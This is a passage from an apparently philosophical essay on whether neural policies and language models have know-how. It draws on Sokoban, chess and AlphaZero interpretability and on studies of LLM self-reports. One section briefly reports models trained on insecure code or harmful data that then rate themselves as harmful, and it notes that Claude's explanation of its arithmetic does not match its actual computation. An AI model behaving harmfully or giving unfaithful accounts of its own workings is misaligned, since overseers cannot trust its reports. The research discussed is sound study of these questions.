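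*RoboIRS* (2026) trains a classifier on a policy's activations and then adds the classifier's weights back in while the robot is working. It also describes COAST, a method that compares activity from successful and failed attempts and pushes the policy towards the pattern found in successes.

These results are useful to engineers, but they support weaker conclusions than the Sokoban studies do. If activating a group associated with "fast" speeds up an arm, something inside the policy controls speed and is connected to the language model's word for it. But a mechanism can control speed without representing it, so this doesn't show that the policy represents where the arm will be in ten seconds, or that anything in it could misrepresent that position.

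### Rules of thumb and faulty maps

A network can also play well without looking ahead, by using many rules of thumb that each fit a certain pattern on the board. For example, it could recognise that a knight attacking two pieces at once is often well placed. Jenner and colleagues accept that Leela may do this in many positions. They showed that Leela can look ahead, but not that it usually does, because they chose puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network failed. Their results were also weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move.

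Even when the chess network Leela looks ahead, something else may decide its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped at each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, it had the right move at some layer but replaced it in the final output. Tests like those of Jenner and colleagues showed that look-ahead was working normally in these positions. The right move was usually a sacrifice, and Leela usually replaced it with a quiet move. When the researchers pushed the network's activity away from safe play, it found the right move in 71.7% of these puzzles.

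In 97% of them, the part of the network that estimates the chance of winning gave a higher estimate after the right move than after the move Leela chose. This can be explained by a general preference for safe moves that outweighed the result of looking ahead, without supposing that Leela lost its nerve as a person might. An intervention can show that a representation affects behaviour without showing that the representation determines that behaviour.

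The Sokoban network also shows that a policy can use local rules and still have a plan. Each rule passes activity only to nearby squares, but together the rules produce a path across the board that controls what the agent does many moves later. Local rules form a plan when they combine to govern later actions, rather than each triggering a move separately.

However, the network's plans become unreliable outside the conditions it was trained in, although it coped with five or six boxes instead of the usual four. When Bush and colleagues added a wall in the middle of a level, the plan changed to go round it, but when they opened a shortcut by removing a wall, the plan sometimes stayed the same. In levels with no agent, the network still drew paths from boxes to targets, but in some cases the paths later disappeared, for no known reason.

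The network also struggled with larger levels. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its final stage so that it could play on larger boards. It solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 squares wide but failed at 16, no matter how much extra time it had. In a later study, they found that activity fades as a path gets longer, and that multiplying certain weights by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25 squares wide. Larger increases could make the plan loop. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle sometimes also changed which path the network chose, in ways the researchers couldn't explain. So the network's internal map works well enough for ordinary levels, but it isn't a general understanding of walls, boxes and distance.

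### Applying the tests

The accounts of know-how suggest five tests for a policy. Does it behave skilfully in varied conditions? Does one internal cause produce many of its performances? Can any of its internal states be wrong? Can it use those states for other tasks? Does a goal guide what it does?

| Test | Sokoban network | Four-weight pole balancer |
|---|---|---|
| Outward disposition | Solves new levels and goes round new walls, but fails on long zigzags | Recovers from many tilts, but never adjusts if someone swaps the motor's wires |
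| Common cause | The same channels and weights build paths in every level | One weight affects every response to the pole's angle |
| Possibility of error | A plan can lead through a blocked corridor, and the network can correct it before the agent moves | Only if we count the input as being about the angle, and nothing corrects it |
| Availability to other tasks | Works for new layouts and extra boxes, but only for solving Sokoban | None |
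| Guidance by a goal | Paths grow back from the targets, and changing a path redirects the agent | No state stands for an upright pole |

The pole balancer and the Sokoban network are both disposed to succeed, and both meet Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge. Since even the pole balancer meets those conditions, meeting them can't be what makes the Sokoban network interesting.

The third and fifth tests separate the Sokoban network from a thermostat or Watt's governor. The network has a state about pushes the agent hasn't made yet. This state can be wrong, and the network often corrects it when walls are in the way. The thermostat and the governor have nothing like this. The case for calling this state content is as good as the case for calling the human motor system's predictions content, and in one respect better, because researchers can change the state directly and see what the agent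 does.

It is also reasonable to say that the network has the goal of getting boxes to targets, since its paths connect the two even when there is no agent on the board. Nothing suggests that it aims to maximise its reward. Its preference for whichever path connects first is evidence against this, because the reward penalises long routes.

The network does badly on the fourth test. Someone who understands how boxes move in Sokoban could use that understanding to set a puzzle for a friend or to trap a box on purpose. The network uses its plans only to solve the current level, so they are more like what Stich called subdoxastic states than like beliefs. We can say that the network has a plan, but it is much harder to say that it *knows* how boxes move in the sense that a person does. For the same reason, it remains doubtful whether the skill belongs to an agent.

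### Whether the content is only a label

A sceptic can object that researchers choose what a probe looks for. They decide that a number means "the agent will push a box up from here", train a probe to find it, and then conclude that the network represents it. The number might only correlate with what the agent will do, as a tree's rings correlate with its age, without representing it.

Researchers chose the labels, but their choice didn't determine which labels would predict the effects of changing the network. A probe could predict the label "next box" with an F1 score of 74.2%, yet acting on that label had almost no effect. The label for pushes did let researchers predict what would happen when they changed the network, including a case in which they started a detour and the network completed it.

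The sceptic is right that we could give the same predictions in terms of channels and weights, without mentioning boxes, and Hutto and Myin could say the same about the brain. But a description of the weights alone wouldn't show what the five separately trained networks have in common, since their channels are in different places and their numbers differ. In each network, some channels stand for pushes in a certain direction. Nor would it show why the path through the wall was a *mistake*, which depends on there being a wall on the board.

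It is less clear what kind of content the plan has. In the probing experiments, the plan counts as a prediction of what the agent will do, which is wrong if the agent does something else. But the plan also causes the agent's actions, so it resembles Anscombe's shopping list. In that case, if the agent does something else, perhaps the fault lies in the action and not in the plan. Bush and colleagues' experiments don't show which reading is right.

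The negative numbers at walls are easier to interpret because they are more like the detective's record. They are supposed to match the board, and they don't make anything into a wall. When the researchers turned one of them positive, the error was in the number.

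## Putting a policy's skill into words

Researchers can tell from the Sokoban network's activations where it is about to push a box, although the network can't put this into words. Whether we can describe a policy well doesn't settle whether it knows anything. A few equations describe Watt's governor completely, but they don't show that it knows anything about steam engines. A policy that nobody can describe may still have states that are right or wrong about the world, even if we have no words for them.

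Who gives the description matters more. A correct description by outsiders shows that they have understood something about the policy. But if the policy describes itself correctly, and not by luck, then whatever guides its actions is also available for talking about them. Such a self-description would be some evidence of the availability that the Sokoban network lacks.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

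AlphaZero is a chess program that learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the program for ideas that people didn't already have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. In each position, the search rates one line of play above the others. Schut and colleagues looked for a list of weights, most of them zero, that makes the weighted sum of the network's activations higher along the top-rated line than along the others. Suppose there are only two activations, with values (3, 1) and then (4, 2) on the top-rated line, and (1, 1) and then (2, 3) on a lower-rated one. The weights (1, 0) give sums of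 3 and 4 on the top-rated line and 1 and 2 on the other. Schut and colleagues call such a list a concept. A concept works much like a probe, but nobody has to decide in advance what it should detect.

They then discarded most of the concepts. To find out which ones a learner could pick up, they took an early version of AlphaZero that seldom agreed with the finished program in positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest, which eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. Next they kept only the concepts that they could reconstruct better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. That removed 27.1% of the remainder, so about 17 out of every 1,000 candidates would survive both stages.

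Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
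| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square, e3. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance exposes the black king slightly. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which wouldn't work if the pawn hadn't moved.

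Only four players took part, and each studied different concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the examples may just have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. They ran a similar check on early versions of AlphaZero, which learned less from random positions than from positions chosen to illustrate a concept, but they report no such comparison for the grandmasters. So the players probably got better at finding AlphaZero's moves, but it is less clear that they learned these particular concepts.

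### Old content or a new description

The grandmasters in this experiment learned from examples, much as someone might learn from Stanley's boxer by watching him act out his punches. They never saw a name or description for any of AlphaZero's concepts, and the method doesn't produce one. Schut and colleagues tried to describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. But they warn that their description may miss much of the concept, and that it isn't obvious what two of their own examples of it have in common.

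AlphaZero was choosing these moves before anyone described the concepts behind them, so there was already something to describe. The positions for each concept also share something that a learner can pick up, because training on some of them helped so much with the others. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that strengthening concepts inside the network changes how it plays.

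But the researchers chose to define a concept as a short list of weights, and a different definition might have divided up the same skill differently. The grandmasters may have formed yet another idea, which leads them to AlphaZero's move about half the time. The researchers seem to have found a new description of an existing pattern, and the players then seem to have acquired a skill of their own. We can't tell from this whether AlphaZero represents the pawn's advance as a weakness or only prefers lines in which it happens.

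### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Language models can answer questions about how they do things, so researchers can compare those answers with what happens inside the models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They traced how it adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps.

The model uses two routes at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

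When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They traced its calculation in this conversation too and found the same two routes, so it hadn't switched to the method taught in schools. Its reply was partly right, since the last digit does come from 6 and 9, but the researchers didn't find the rest of the procedure it described.

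Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add separately, through changes to its weights that made its answers more accurate. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) concludes that Claude seems unaware of its own strategy.

We could tell that the catchers' account of their gaze was false because a fielder who followed it would miss the ball. We can't test Claude's account of how it adds in the same way, because carrying the 1 gives the right answer. Only evidence from inside the model counts against that account, and this evidence is limited. Lindsey and colleagues trace a simplified copy of the network and then check the results on the original, and they say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

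Other researchers have found similar methods of addition, though. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and proposed that the models add by turning it like the hand of a clock. On a ten-hour clock, moving 9 hours forward from 6 takes you to 5. The research company Goodfire describes a part of a model that uses several such clocks in parallel, each of which narrows down the answer. To add 6 and 8, it gets 0 on a two-hour clock, 4 on a five-hour clock and 4 on a ten-hour clock.

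### Models that name what they have learned

Models sometimes describe themselves correctly without being trained to do so. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models on examples that showed a behaviour but never named it. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a model trained to write computer code with security flaws could then state, "The code I write is insecure." *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which trains models to report learned behaviours, notes that models do this unreliably without such training.

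These reports can change as the behaviour changes. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on material known to make models behave harmfully, and then on material known to reverse the effect. The harmful models rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original or corrected models did, although the researchers hadn't shown them examples of their own behaviour.

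A model could describe its behavior accurately without observing it, because training may change something that affects everything the model writes, including what it writes about itself. A man in a foul mood may snap at his friends and also call himself a horrible person, without noticing that he snapped. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) give some support to this explanation in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. They produced accurate self-descriptions by training only a very small addition to a model's weights, and could reproduce nearly all of the addition's effects by adding a single list of numbers to the model's activations. The lists for different tasks were independent, which suggests that the models have no general ability to observe what they do.

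*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes that a report is faithful when the model uses some of the same internal machinery to decide and to report. By this standard, Claude's account of addition seems to fail, because the parts that add don't appear to shape the explanation. The paper also found that accurate reports appeared quite suddenly, long after good decisions did. In the sugar factory, too, people's own performance improved some time before their instructions became useful to others.

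Some self-reports go beyond naming a behaviour. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment on models that had learned to weigh the features of several options, as someone might weigh a flat's rent against its size. When asked how much each feature had mattered, the models gave answers that correlated with the true weights at 0.54 and 0.50, which means the answers shared only 25% to 29% of their variation with the weights (the square of the correlation). After training on examples of accurate reports, the correlations for new kinds of choice rose to 0.74 and 0.75, or about 55% of the variation. The training also improved reports about preferences that the experimenters hadn't instilled. But such preferences are stable traits, and a model can report them without knowing the steps behind a particular choice.

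A model might also learn to describe itself as an outsider would, by picking up general facts about how models behave. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models to describe either their own internal workings or those of another model. A model generally learned to explain itself better than another model learned to explain it, even when the other model was much more capable. This suggests a model has some access to its own workings that outsiders lack.

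It is hard to measure how much this access contributes, because training a model to describe its behaviour can also change that behaviour. Suppose a model gives in to a user's objections 30% of the time, and researchers train it to report "30%". If the training lowers the true figure to 20%, a model that has only memorised the answer will still report 30%. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that models' explanations followed the changed behaviour more closely than the answers they had been trained to give. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) is more sceptical. In one of its tests, models seemed to predict their own behaviour better after training, but the average behaviour of other models also became a better predictor of it, because training had made each model more typical. Only improvement beyond the gain from using that average could count as self-knowledge.

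Even a model that accurately predicts its own behavior may not be able to predict which method it will use. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which models had to predict which of two equally suitable rules they would use in a given situation. They did only slightly better than chance.

### Stating the right move and making another

A model can also describe a good method and then fail to follow it. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma2 27B, a mid-sized model from Google, a game with several coloured buttons. Each button gives rewards that vary around its own average, and the player has 50 pushes to collect as much as possible. Pushing only the button that has given the best rewards so far is risky, because another might have a higher average.

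A standard solution gives each button a score that includes a bonus for uncertainty. In a common version, the score is

average reward + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

where *t* is the number of pushes so far and *n* is the number of times the player has pushed that button. Suppose that after 11 pushes, green has paid 0.5 on average over ten pushes, and blue has paid 0.3 on its only push. Green scores 0.5 + 0.69 = 1.19, while blue scores 0.3 + 2.19 = 2.49. If the player has never pushed red, its bonus is unlimited, so the rule chooses red.

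Schmied and colleagues told the model to write out this kind of rule, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button 87% of the time. But even when its calculation was correct, it chose the button with the highest score in only 21% of cases. In 58%, it chose the best of the buttons it had already tried. In the example, it would work out that it should push red, but push blue instead.

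When the researchers made the model try every button at the start, it did almost as well as the standard solution, so its main problem was failing to try new buttons. Rewarding smaller versions of the model for good results made them explore more and lowered their losses. The experiment covered only small and mid-sized models, and stronger ones may follow their own calculations better.

This looks like a familiar case in philosophy, the ski instructor who can teach a stunt she can't do herself. Some philosophers say she knows how to do it, which would show that know-how doesn't require ability. Others say she knows only how it is done, or how her pupils could do it. She may be too old or too weak to do the stunt, and more lessons wouldn't change that.

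But Gemma is able to push red. It only has to write the word "red", which it has just done in its own calculation. It is more like Leela, the chess network that found the right sacrifice at one of its layers and then played a safe move, than like Ryle's stupid chess player, who knows the maxims but can't see which one applies. Something else in Gemma, perhaps a tendency to repeat what has worked, outweighs the result of its calculation.

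This is awkward for the program model of practical thought. Gemma has the right instructions, and they end in operations it can carry out. If that is enough for know-how, Gemma knows how to play well even though it usually doesn't. Pavese could answer that having a program in the relevant sense means the instructions control what one does. That seems right, but then we can't establish that a system has the know-how by reading the instructions it writes.

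### Whether some skills can't be described at all

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that the most valuable skills are inexpressible in principle, in people as well as in language models. One of his arguments concerns expert systems, programs from the 1980s that followed IF-THEN rules collected from human experts:

1. Suppose that we could fully explain a language model.
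2. Then some set of rules that people can read would describe everything it does.
3. Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system.
4. But expert systems are weaker than language models.
5. So no such set of rules exists.

The fourth step is true of the expert systems that people built, but it doesn't follow that every possible set of rules is weaker. The experts who supplied the rules may just have been bad at describing what they did, as the surgeons were.

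Cheng's other argument is about why skill should resist description. In an ancient Chinese story, Cook Ding carves oxen with perfect ease. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones at the blade, which depends on how deep the blade has gone. That depends on how hard he pushed, which depends on the earlier angle of his wrist. Cheng calls these variables continuously coupled. He thinks language and rules are made of separate pieces, so they can't capture these variables however many pieces we use. The sociologist Harry Collins, by contrast, thought that we can fully explain the physics of riding a bicycle, but that people can't calculate fast enough to use the explanation while they ride.

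Continuous coupling doesn't by itself prevent description. Watt's governor is continuously coupled to its engine, yet equations describe the two completely. An equation made of a few separate symbols can cover infinitely many values, though Cheng counts equations among our "discrete" tools. The line of arithmetic for the pole balancer does this, even though the best push in any situation depends on all four inputs together. The models that add by turning a helix also work with continuous, interacting numbers, and the comparison with a clock explains much of what they do.

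An exact description of a trained policy always exists, because the policy's weights are a finite list of numbers and we know how to combine them. At five seconds per weight, someone could read out the 13,586 weights of one of Kundu's Atari policies in about 19 hours. Gemma2's 27 billion would take more than 4,000 years. Such a description is complete but useless for teaching, predicting or explaining. Nobody who listened to the Atari policy's weights would learn to play Atari, or find out what the policy will do when an enemy appears on the left.

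Asking whether a skill can be described is too simple, because we usually want a description that is accurate, short enough to understand and useful to someone. Some skills may have no such description. Cheng cites a 2025 theorem that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong about some inputs, but the theorem doesn't establish how many errors there must be or how serious they are. It also concerns length, the kind of limit that Cheng says isn't the real obstacle. He accepts that a thick enough manual could, in theory, describe what Cook Ding does.

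Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, suggest a different obstacle. Some unspoken knowledge comes out when someone asks the right question, as it did when researchers prompted the surgeons, but some disappears when its owner tries to spell it out, as with Polanyi's example of a pianist who falters when he attends to his fingers. Chuma and colleagues built a computer memory with a similar property. It can rank the routes between its records when certain storage clashes are left in place, but it loses the ranking when they are all repaired to make every step exact. The researchers can still state the general law behind the ranking. Someone studying a frozen policy can also avoid the pianist's difficulty, because she can examine a copy without disturbing the original.

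### What a report is evidence of

We can learn how someone did something from her report only if she would probably have said something else had she done it differently. If Claude is equally likely to say that it carried the 1 whether or not it did, its answer gives no information about its method, just as the CoinRun agent's success in training couldn't show which goal it had. The answer is still evidence that the model has learned how people explain addition. The self-ratings from Vaugrante and colleagues' models are more informative, because the ratings rose and fell with the training.

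The same standard applies to people. Skilled players described their gaze no better than people who rarely played, so we can't use these descriptions to work out who catches well or how. It is also weak evidence of ignorance when someone leaves out a step, as the surgeons did, because they may still know it well.

People report what they considered more reliably than why it led them to a decision. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws this distinction and traces the problem to the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people often explain their choices with general beliefs about how such choices work. A juror may correctly remember thinking about the defendant's alibi but be wrong that it decided her vote.

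People are usually reliable about what they are trying to do, as Anscombe emphasised. If a man says he is going out for butter, his words and his walk to the shop normally come from the same intention. We can't assume this about a language model, because Gemma could write down the right button and push a different one a moment later. A model's statement of its goal therefore needs the same check as its account of a method, which is to change the goal and see whether the statement changes with it.

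Researchers could test whether a model's report of how it adds depends on the method it uses. They could train two copies of a model to add in different ways, confirm the difference by examining their internals, and give both copies the same text about arithmetic. If both then reported carrying the 1, we would learn nothing from their reports about how they add. If each copy's report matched its own method, we would have good evidence that the method affects the report, but showing that the model had noticed what it was doing would take further work.
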